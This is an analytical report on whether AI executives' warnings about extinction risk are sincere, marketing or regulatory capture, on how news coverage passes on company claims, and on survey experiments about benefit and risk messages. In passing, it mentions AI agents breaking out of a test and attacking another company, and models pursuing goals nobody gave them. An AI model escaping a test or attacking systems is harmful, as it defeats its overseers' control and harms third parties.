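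Amodei also accused rival leaders of what Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, calls "vibes-based" positioning. Critics had been making a similar accusation against him since September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Suleyman sided with Amodei.

### Leaders who play down extreme risk

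Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in August 2026 on what AI could do for people. He found it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom", which Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, reads as a probable jab at Amodei. Wang's November warning is in some tension with Zuckerberg's remark, but it concerned a rival's attitude to human control, not extinction.

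Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and that it was "no different than how microwaves work". At an event that year, he accepted that no AI should be able to learn without a person involved. In September 2026 he declared that AGI had arrived, and he presented this as a success.

Microsoft's executives have taken different public positions on AGI. Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", but his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed that year's extinction statement, and in 2026 Suleyman forecast that most office work would be automated.

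These men also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies build faster, and Meta wants people to welcome a personal AI into their lives. If Amodei's shares in Anthropic are a reason to discount his fears, Huang's shares in Nvidia are also a reason to discount his calm.

### What the critics allege, and what it predicts

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the simplest version of the advertising argument. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, which will pay off only if the technology is powerful enough to enter every part of life. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), he writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He says warnings can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not", and doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

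A subtler version of the argument is that safety is a selling point. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, argues that Anthropic's work to prevent catastrophes also makes its models more reliable, which business customers value. In the essay, Amodei repeatedly mentions Claude's "constitution", which guides its behaviour and sets it apart from competitors' products. Kahn calls the essay a "novella-length marketing message" but thinks Amodei means it. Quartz likewise read it as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement".

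Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but objects that every one of his proposals would help Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Karpf worries most about the evaluators. If they earn much less than the engineers they sit beside, they will want jobs at Anthropic, and if the company's backers pay them as well as the engineers, they will depend on those backers. Karpf compares this to Enron and the accountants who were supposed to check its books. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the government sends them and they can impose fines.

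Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. She told the Associated Press that AI systems are already helping to kill people in war, yet "once again we're talking about existential risk" (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). On this view, companies would rather discuss extinction than surveillance, hacking or their data centres.

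If these accounts differ about the facts, they should lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Earlier statements | Experts with nothing to sell | Lobbying | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The speaker gave the same warning before it could pay | Many share the fear | Supports rules that bind his own company, even at a cost | Warnings follow new evidence of danger |
| Advertising | Warnings start or grow when there is a product or share to sell | Most are much calmer | Resists rules that would slow sales | Warnings cluster before launches and listings |
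| Regulatory capture | Warnings start when rivals threaten | Most are much calmer | Seeks rules that cost rivals more | Warnings cluster when governments are writing rules |
| Distraction | Warnings start when present harms draw criticism | Most worry more about present harms | Resists rules on present harms | Warnings follow scandals |

### Earlier statements and independent experts

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, rejects all three cynical accounts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). His best evidence is about Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate on how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race and hoped AI developers could cooperate. He then hired an adviser,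 who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. According to the adviser, Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

The September 2026 plan is recognisably the same idea, which dates from nine years earlier, before Anthropic existed. This makes it very hard to believe that Amodei made up the danger for money, to sell shares that autumn.

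Altman's record is less clear. His 2015 post also predates his company, but OpenAI began as a project to make AI safe, so fear of AI helped it attract money and researchers from the start. Since then he has been frightened, then cheerful, then frightened again. New evidence can explain some of these changes, but it can't easily explain why, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, he complained in August about too much talk of risk and then asked the Security Council for "extreme care" in September. He may have changed his mind as he learned more about the breach, and he may also have seen that the mood had changed.

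To show what independent experts think, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Bengio, who has no large AI company, now campaigns about the danger, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to do the same. Others have given up jobs or risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

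Alexander concludes that outsiders are "just as concerned" as people at the companies, but the survey figures he gives can't show that because they don't compare the two groups. Field's smaller survey found academics much less worried about AGI than AI safety researchers. Karpf adds that AI safety is "a very small world", so some of its outside experts are less independent than they look. Still, most outsiders don't find the fear far-fetched, which they would have to for the cynical accounts to be right.

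The journalist Garrison Lovely offers a different reply. He argues that if talk of extinction helped technology companies, the richest of them should be doing the most of it. Instead, the leaders of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly dismissed the idea, and Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI came closer to profit and power. Lehane's appeal supports Lovely's argument, since a company that thought fear was good for business would be unlikely to ask people to stop. So does Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials, which found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Advertisers would probably have used the threat of extinction if it attracted customers.

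This argument is stronger against the claim that fear sells to everyone than against Kahn's version. A company that markets itself as cautious gains from warnings that would hurt one that markets itself as fun. Investors may also respond to warnings differently from shoppers.

### Lobbying

Executives' requests to governments should reveal more about their motives than their essays do, because a law has real consequences for their companies. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on the most advanced AI. Their opposition is evidence against the theory that the whole industry uses fear to get itself regulated. It also makes OpenAI's warnings look less sincere, especially since Altman had asked Congress for licensing a year earlier.

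Anthropic has been more consistent. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose their safety practices. In June 2026 Amodei went further and asked for a system like the one for aircraft, in which qualified outsiders test the most advanced models and the government can block a release. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself is unfair, given the June proposal and September's call for governments to make other companies accept evaluators.

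Karpf is more convincing when he says that the rules would favour Anthropic. The company already does most of the testing it wants the law to require, so its rivals would have more to change. An agreement among competitors to slow down can also look a lot like a cartel, and Amodei admits that parts of his plan are "legally challenging". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That limit would hold Anthropic back considerably, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and is already helping to develop the next model, but it might also preserve Anthropic's lead.

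Some details of the proposals count against the claim that the companies are seeking regulatory capture. Amodei's testing rule would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which spares small developers. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not entrench the leading companies and should support developers who release their models openly. Amodei has also called for higher taxes, possibly aimed at the outsize profits he expects AI companies to make, which a company seeking capture would not usually propose.

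The distraction theory fits the evidence less well. Amodei built his September essay around a hacking incident, one of the subjects that Shoker says the companies want to avoid. In June he wrote at length about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and said AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices caused by their data centres. In the same passage, however, he called hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for economic anxiety. People who live beside a data centre may hear that as the dismissal Shoker has in mind. Her point about attention could also be right even if nobody intended to distract the public, because journalists have limited space.

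### The share listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to a dated photograph of Amodei at the opening bell in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). That was 68 days after *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI was also planning a listing. The Associated Press reported that both companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital, and that they hoped to achieve political goals before the midterm elections.

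Faster progress in AI can explain both the warnings and the share listing, though the coincidence looks damning. This progress made Anthropic more valuable, which made this a good year to sell shares, and it made the models more dangerous. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an 80% chance that a company would issue such warnings before a listing if it wanted to raise the share price, and a 60% chance if the summer's events had honestly frightened its leaders. If the sceptic began with even odds between the two motives, the warnings should raise the probability of the sales motive only to 57%.

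Warnings also carry risks for a company selling shares. They might prompt a government to limit its product, and a promise to "slow down as much as necessary" means giving up revenue if the danger is real. Amodei softened this by arguing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf infers from the listing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

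The warnings continued after the shares were sold. Six days after the listing, Amodei was still saying, in his reply to Mills, that AI might need limits on its ability to build more powerful systems. This is only mild evidence of sincerity, because his company still had a share price that such statements could affect.

### Mixed motives and the truth of a warning

Alexander and Serazio disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander shows that Amodei's fears are older than his company, which rebuts the claim that he invented them. Serazio describes the warnings' current effect. Someone can believe for thirteen years that AI is dangerous, found a company on that belief, and then find that saying so attracts engineers, customers and capital. He would find it hard to tell how much each reason influenced him.

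Amodei's strategy for Anthropic makes the safety and profit motives almost impossible to separate. He wants to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract talent and competitors copy them. He says this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If leading the industry makes AI safer, then nearly anything profitable can count as a safety measure, including a share listing. Decisions in which safety and profit conflict reveal more about the company's motives. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. An outsider would want to know how much it gave up each time, and how often it chose revenue or its lead instead.

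Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei's warnings from the opposite direction. He is frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open them with AI's great potential, and that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that things will go well if everyone does their job. *We Must Pace the Frontier* does begin with cured diseases and the death of Amodei's father from an illness that became curable a few years later. Commercial pressure could therefore be making the warnings milder than the private fear behind them. Lovely thinks this happened to Altman.

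Knowing the motive behind a warning would not show whether the danger is real. Amodei was presumably sincere in his forecast about code, but it was much too early for most of the world's software. Someone who only wanted to sell shares could have warned in June 2026 that AI agents would break out of a test and attack another company, and the warning would have come true within weeks. To judge the botnet warning, people need to know how capable the next models are, how often they pursue goals that nobody gave them, and how well the safeguards work.

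Motive matters more when outsiders can't check those things, because the company holds the evidence and chooses what to release. Motive also matters when choosing a remedy. Someone can accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still agree with Karpf that Anthropic shouldn't pick its own inspectors.

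## How news coverage passes on company claims

A reporter with 600 words to cover one of Amodei's long essays has room for only a few of its sentences, and tends to pick ones with a date, a large number or a memorable phrase. The conditions Amodei attaches to those claims are the easiest thing to cut. An editor then writes a headline of about ten words, which is all some readers will see.

### An AGI forecast and its headlines

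Gizmodo kept the word "probably" when it repeated Altman's forecast that AGI would "probably get developed" before January 2029. In September 2026, Brockman in effect told reporters that the forecast had come true.

His "I think we're there" came with several hedges and no definition, at a product launch by a company that was planning to sell shares. Five reports handled all this differently:

| Report | Headline | What the article added |
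|---|---|---|
| Fried | "Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts | Two hedges: the belief was Brockman's own, and users could decide |
| Constantin | OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived | A definition: systems generally smarter than humans |
| Franzen | Begins "Welcome to the AGI era" | Another definition: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work |
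| Information Age | OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree | Australian specialists who disputed the claim |
| Siegler | OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour | More hedges, and the view that AGI is now a marketing term |

Four of the five headlines play on Brockman's own phrase, so OpenAI influenced the coverage just by supplying a good line. The hedges did better in the articles than in the headlines. In Constantin's headline "I think we're there" became "AGI has arrived", and in Fried's the speaker was OpenAI, although Brockman had avoided calling his remark a formal declaration. (Fried's wording is defensible, since the company's president was speaking at the company's own briefing.)

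Definitions are a bigger problem. Brockman offered no definition, so reporters supplied their own, and Constantin and Franzen described two different achievements. Siegler directly raised OpenAI's commercial motive as a conflict of interest, as Axios had done with Altman's 2024 essay.

### Who gets quoted

Researchers have tried to measure how often companies shape AI news by counting sources in large samples of coverage, beginning with a 2018 study of eight months of coverage in six British outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. It also reports that 33% of the articles drew on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice as many as drew on academics and six times as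 many as drew on government. Rasmus Nielsen, the institute's director, instead gives the 33% as a share of individual sources (Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*).

Industry sources are also common in later counts. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. People working in commercial technology made up 67% of those quoted, while civil society groups supplied 3.5% of those mentioned. Reporters called company insiders "AI experts", but one article introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat doesn't state how many articles she read, so a few long pieces about one company could have skewed the percentages.

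The most recent figures come from CARMA, a firm that monitors the media for corporate clients. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles from January to June 2026. Chief executives made up 30% of commentators, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22% and academics 14%. Executives therefore made up 55% of commentators, but some were from banks and other businesses that use AI, so the share from frontier AI companies must be lower.

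CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* put chief executives at 43% of the top commentator groups for 2025. Their share may not have fallen much since. If CARMA had no separate group for other executives in 2025, the comparable figure for 2026 is 30 out of 75, or 40%.

Marketing-Interactive also changed the meaning of that 43%, presenting it as chief executives' share in amplifying AI's benefits. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that chief executives featured in just over one in ten of the articles. If each article had at most one type of commentator, CARMA would have found a commentator in only about a quarter of them. The other articles may still have relied on company announcements, which a count of commentators would miss.

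News coverage of AI executives is concentrated on a few people. In the first half of 2026, Musk had 30% of the coverage that CARMA counted for ten leading figures, Altman had 28%, and Amodei had 17%, up from 4% in 2025. Sanchis attributes Amodei's rise to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI, after years in which the company's talk of safety had attracted little notice. That is plausible, since journalists are drawn to conflict, but Amodei also published a long essay about AI's dangers in January 2026. Hassabis often discusses extreme risks in interviews, but he had only 3% of the coverage, so few readers will have seen those warnings in the news.

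In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from November 2020 to November 2022, both by hand and with software. The software overestimated the role of politicians because it counted names, and journalists often name people without reporting what they say. In the manual analysis, they found that business people and scientists both had a strong voice, and that journalists themselves supplied much of the context.

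*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that news articles about AI stressed benefits over costs more often when they quoted people with a stake in the product under discussion. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Of the articles that quoted only such people, 71% stressed benefits over costs, compared with 46% of those that also quoted other sources and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

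The choice of sources may not have caused the difference. A reporter covering a successful launch has good news to tell and may call only the company that made the product. Of the articles that quoted only interested parties, 21% still stressed costs, because the journalists added criticism of their own. That share was 38% at the *New York Times* and 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Industry and academic authors in Swedish newspapers

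Companies and academics can make their arguments on the opinion pages without a reporter in between. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, 74 of them really about it. Three coders divided up the articles and recorded whether risk was part of the core argument and, if so, whether the risk was short-term (a concrete problem now or soon) or long-term (a hypothetical or existential one).

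The published table has a mistake. For every group except academics, the column total differs from the sum of the cells above it.

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Sum of cells | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Industry and academic together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
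| Political | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 | 74 | 74 |

Both sets of totals add up to 74, and the text of the paper repeats the published totals. Most likely, Bruinsma and colleagues moved a few articles to a different affiliation in one count and forgot to in the other. The academic figures are probably accurate, and the industry figures may be off by an article or so.

Going by the table's cells, academics made risk a core argument in 22 of 31 articles (71%), and industry authors in 7 of 16 (44%). The gap is in the expected direction, but the sample is tiny. If both groups were equally likely to make risk a core argument, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. No computer scientist wrote any of the eleven articles on long-term risk, and the figures for that topic are weaker still because one mathematician wrote four of them.

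Academics wrote 42% of the Swedish pieces but made up 14% of commentators in CARMA's 2026 sample. The samples also differ in country and period, but format probably explains much of the gap. Professors can submit a piece whenever they like, while reporters on deadline need someone to comment on whatever a company has just announced.

### Mostly positive, or swinging between promise and danger

Researchers disagree about the tone of AI news. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen also cites early work on British headlines about generative AI, which presented it sometimes as a solution to society's problems and sometimes as an imminent danger. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, an analysis of American news organisations, similarly found a mix of promise and fears, from lost jobs to existential risk.

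In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used AI models to rate 8,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil.

| Study | Period | What the researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
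| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021–June 2022 | Whether benefits or costs dominated | 46% benefits, 37% costs |
| University of Manchester | June 2020–September 2023 | Recurring ideas about AI | AI as inevitable, with an uncertain course |
| Piper and Pearman | January 2022–September 2024 | Positive, neutral or negative tone | 33% negative in North America, 13–15% elsewhere |
| CARMA | 2025 | Positive, factual, balanced or negative tone | 57% positive, 13% negative |
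| Sanchis | January–June 2026 | The same | 47% positive, 28% negative |

The choice of outlet accounts for some of the disagreement. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, benefits dominated in 58% of *Wall Street Journal* articles and 29% of *Washington Post* articles. The *Journal* also supplied almost half the sample, so the overall lead for benefits depends heavily on one business newspaper.

North American outlets were much more negative about AI than outlets elsewhere, but they were even more negative about other subjects (41% of the comparison articles). Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to teach a cautionary lesson than articles from other regions, but only 5 points more likely after adjusting for the region's more negative tone in general. An executive who complains that American journalists are hostile to AI may mostly be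 noticing their negative tone toward all subjects.

The articles Vicsek and colleagues coded predate ChatGPT, so their 2026 paper isn't evidence about current coverage. Journalists hardly mentioned AGI in those articles, and when they did, they tended to criticise it as hype. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned the fear of mass job losses. By 2026 AI stories were often about layoffs, cybercrime and war, which helps explain why CARMA's negative share doubled in a year. Part of the increase may also come from new countries, because CARMA expanded from 37 national markets to 45.

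How researchers code an article can matter just as much. In CARMA's 2026 data, 47% of coverage was positive, while 67% of the mentions of opportunities or risks were about opportunities. These measures can differ because an article that lists three uses for a product and one lawsuit can still leave a bad impression. Averages also hide extremes. Suppose a newspaper runs eight positive stories about new products, one about AI ending disease and one about AI causing human extinction. A researcher who scores all ten will call the coverage 90% positive, but a reader who mainly remembers the last two will say that it swings between extreme optimism and extreme pessimism.

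News coverage can also pass on companies' assumptions, not just their tone. Magalhães and Smit found that all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable, even when they reported on power struggles and compared AI to nuclear weapons. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies develop and release AI. A reporter can be critical of AI and still repeat the assumption Barkett found in Altman's and Amodei's essays, that nobody really decides whether AI arrives.

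Vicsek and colleagues found that few articles used the language of hype. When it appeared, it usually filled only a sentence or two and was connected to someone from industry with a stake in the product. Journalists more often wrote that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. They quoted the hype more than they adopted it, though quoting it still exposed readers to the companies' promises.

### What people see outside the news

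None of these counts shows who read the articles. Most cover large newspapers and give a front-page story the same weight as a brief item that hardly anyone read. They also leave out company statements that reach people directly.

Sanchis reports that AI has become a more common subject on the hundred most popular podcasts, and that chief executives use them to present a favourable view at length. A long interview leaves room for hedges, such as Altman's doubt about how soon the nanobots he described would arrive. People who see only a short clip on social media may not hear that doubt.

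Ordinary users produce much of the discussion on social media. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21,773 items about language models in health from news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, dated December 2022 to December 2024. The items were generally positive and became more so. TikTok and Reddit users said less about risks than journalists and research institutions did. AI has obvious uses in health, so the pattern may not hold for AGI. The study also measured what people posted, while the platforms' recommendation systems determine how many others see it.

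Company claims can also reach the public through the companies' own AI products. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people who use AI to get information each week had risen from 11% to 24% in a year, though only 6% used it to get news. Someone who asks ChatGPT when AGI will arrive gets an answer from a product made by one of the companies forecasting it, and none of these researchers recorded what such answers contain.

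## Experiments on benefit, risk and timeline messages

Unlike counts of articles, survey experiments can show whether messages change people's minds, at least for the few minutes that a survey lasts. Since 2020, researchers have shown more than 30,000 people randomly chosen texts, headlines or videos about AI and then asked for their views. Warnings usually changed people's views more than promises did, and both affected beliefs about AI more than support for particular policies. Most of the messages were anonymous or came from experts, journalists or invented politicians, so the results are evidence of how people react to the kinds of things executives say, but much weaker evidence of how they react to the executives themselves.

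### Benefit articles and risk articles

In a 2025 paper in *Science Communication*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen made the most direct comparison of benefit and risk messages. They gave some people articles about AI's benefits and others articles about its risks, then measured beliefs about AI's impact on a seven-point scale. Compared with a control group, the benefit articles raised the average by 0.40 points and the risk articles lowered it by 0.80. Only the risk articles changed support for regulating AI.

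A seven-point scale has six steps, so the benefit articles moved the average about 7% of the scale's length and the risk articles about 13%. The average doesn't show how many people moved. It would rise by 0.40 if 40 in every 100 readers moved up one step and the rest stayed put, or if 60 moved up a step and 20 moved down a step. In both cases, at least 40 in every 100 readers didn't become more positive.

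Palm and colleagues removed people who read too fast, but only from the groups that received articles. The control group still included such people, which weakens the comparison. Suppose a fifth of people rush through surveys and rate AI's impact half a point lower than careful people do. Removing them only from the article groups would raise those groups' averages by 0.1 points, even if nobody had learned anything from the articles.

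This error would shift both results in the same direction, so it can't explain why benefit articles raised ratings and risk articles lowered them, but it could explain part of the imbalance. If the true effects were +0.60 and −0.60, an error of −0.20 would produce the published figures. With a fifth of people rushing, the rushers would have to rate AI's impact a full point higher than careful people do, which is a large difference. The imbalance is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. Removing fast readers also means that the effects apply only to people who read the article, and many people who come across an article don't read it.

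The text of the paper also gives identical coefficients for two different outcomes, which can happen by chance but is more often a copying error. None of the articles named a company as its source, so the results can't show whether readers would have trusted a company's version less.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found a similar imbalance when it tested claims about energy on 2,142 Americans. Some people read that AI saves energy and speeds up the shift away from fossil fuels, and others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average. The positive text raised this by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, making the average rating unfavourable.

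However, the positive text was mainly about energy-saving technology in buildings, while the negative one covered AI in general. That may also be why only the negative text affected other beliefs, lowering people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points.

In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, positive messages were followed by a 4.2-point fall in support for regulating AI companies, which was not statistically significant. Their abstract nonetheless states that positive messages lowered support. Negative messages raised support by 5.4 points, but this was significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores changes in the direction the researchers didn't predict. It would narrowly have missed significance on the more common two-sided test. Positive messages had a much clearer effect on support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling, which rose by 15.4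 points after people read a positive text about much the same technology.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on jobs and the economy, run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. An optimistic politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a third combined both views. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7.

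This measure may make the optimistic statement look weaker than it was. The optimistic politician promised policies to promote AI, so people he persuaded might also have wanted politicians to intervene, by supporting AI companies. Participants' written reasons are a better guide to persuasion, and there the pessimistic statement still had more effect, but by a smaller margin. It made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, while the optimistic statement made them 8.3 points more likely to give a pro-market argument.

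In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) studied managers, whose opinions directly affect how firms use AI. They showed each of about 2,000 American and British managers one of three videos, all about two minutes long. One summarised research on AI and productivity, another covered research on AI and job losses, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

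The video about job losses lowered managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. An effect of this size means that about two-thirds of the managers who saw the video fell below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if it had no effect. The video also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations. Since their intention to adopt AI fell too, managers did not respond by replacing workers with AI. The productivity video had no measurable effect on average.

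The oldest of these experiments is an exception. In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 Americans a definition of AI, usually followed by one or two sentences (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). A hopeful version described AI as able to "solve many of the world's problems", and a frightening version warned that it "could spell the end of humanity". On a five-point scale, average support for AI was 0.09 points higher than the control group's among people who read the hopeful version and 0.09 points lower among those who read the frightening one. Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant, but the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was.

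| Experiment | Measure | Benefit message | Risk message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | Beliefs about AI's impact, seven-point scale | +0.40 (7% of the scale) | −0.80 (13%) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment, −100 to 100 | +20.5 (10%) | −29.4 (15%) |
| Battiston and colleagues | Share who want politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +6.7 points |
| Merritt and colleagues | Managers' intention to adopt or promote AI | No average effect | −0.4 to −0.5 standard deviations |
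| Bingaman and colleagues | Support for AI, five-point scale | +0.09 (2%), could be chance | −0.09 (2%), could be chance |

The percentages can't be used to rank the messages because the studies measured responses differently. Brodeur and colleagues asked about the exact subject of their text, which tends to produce large effects, while Bingaman and colleagues asked about AI as a whole after a single-sentence message.

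Bad news may affect people more than good news, or people may respond most to what they haven't already heard. More than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, and only 13% expected it to displace workers, so most of them learned little from the productivity video. The video did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to promote it. Similarly, Battiston and colleagues found that the positive and negative statements each had more effect on people who began with the opposite beliefs.

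Novelty can't be the whole explanation. In the three-country experiment, the pessimistic statement had the larger effect even though 66% of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The warnings may also have been better arguments. Merritt and colleagues matched their videos for length, tone and style, but nobody has a good way to match a promise and a warning for strength.

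### Telling people that AI will take jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Executives often give dates in their forecasts, and many critics assume that a near date frightens people or hurries governments. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang (2025, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*) tested this by randomly dividing 2,440 American adults into four groups. Each of three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing, to arrive in a different year: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

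Menon's university, UC Merced, gave two accounts of the results in its press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). It first reported that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, and later that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang contradict the first account in their abstract, where they write that shorter timelines generally "did not increase concerns about job loss". They did find more concern about technological unemployment in all three groups combined than in the control group. So the forecast that AI would take jobs made people somewhat more worried, but bringing the date closer didn't add to the worry.

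Even if the 2060 result is real, it doesn't follow that a distant date is more frightening than a near one. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. Combining the three forecast groups lowers that to about 0.13. If all three forecasts had small effects of about the same size, chance could easily make one statistically significant and not the other two. Three separate comparisons at the usual 5% level also carry a chance of up to 14% that at least one will look significant when no date has any effect.

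The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since a reader who thinks a 2026 forecast is nonsense has no reason to worry about it. But anyone older than about 30 at the time of the survey would be at or near retirement age by 2060, so it would be odd for that date to make most workers worry more about their own jobs. The experiment didn't measure credibility, so testing this explanation would require asking people how likely they found each forecast.

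Policy views barely moved, whichever date people read. One reason is that any effect passed on through worry would be small. If a forecast raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of extra worry raised support for retraining by 0.3 standard deviations, support would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 17,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, so a sample of 2,440 could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

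Worried people can also disagree about which policy to support. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI might want a basic income, or might think it would cost too much and discourage work. An AI timeline gives her no new information about either argument. Menon and Zhang relate their result to earlier research on other dangers, which often found that making a risk feel closer didn't increase support for policies against it.

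Battiston and colleagues found the same gap between wanting intervention and choosing specific policies. Their pessimistic statement clearly raised demand for intervention, but all three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. For those policies, reading about the issue at all seems to have mattered more than which side the politician took. The pessimistic and optimistic statements did differ clearly in their effect on support for one proposal, a tax on robots.

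The timeline experiment took place before Amodei published his forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and its participants had seen much weaker AI than people have today. People might find a two-year forecast more believable now, but a date alone still seems unlikely to change policy views much.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics such as Sarah Shoker argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it has this effect on readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar in every group. Participants saw five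 items on one topic, which was existential risk, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

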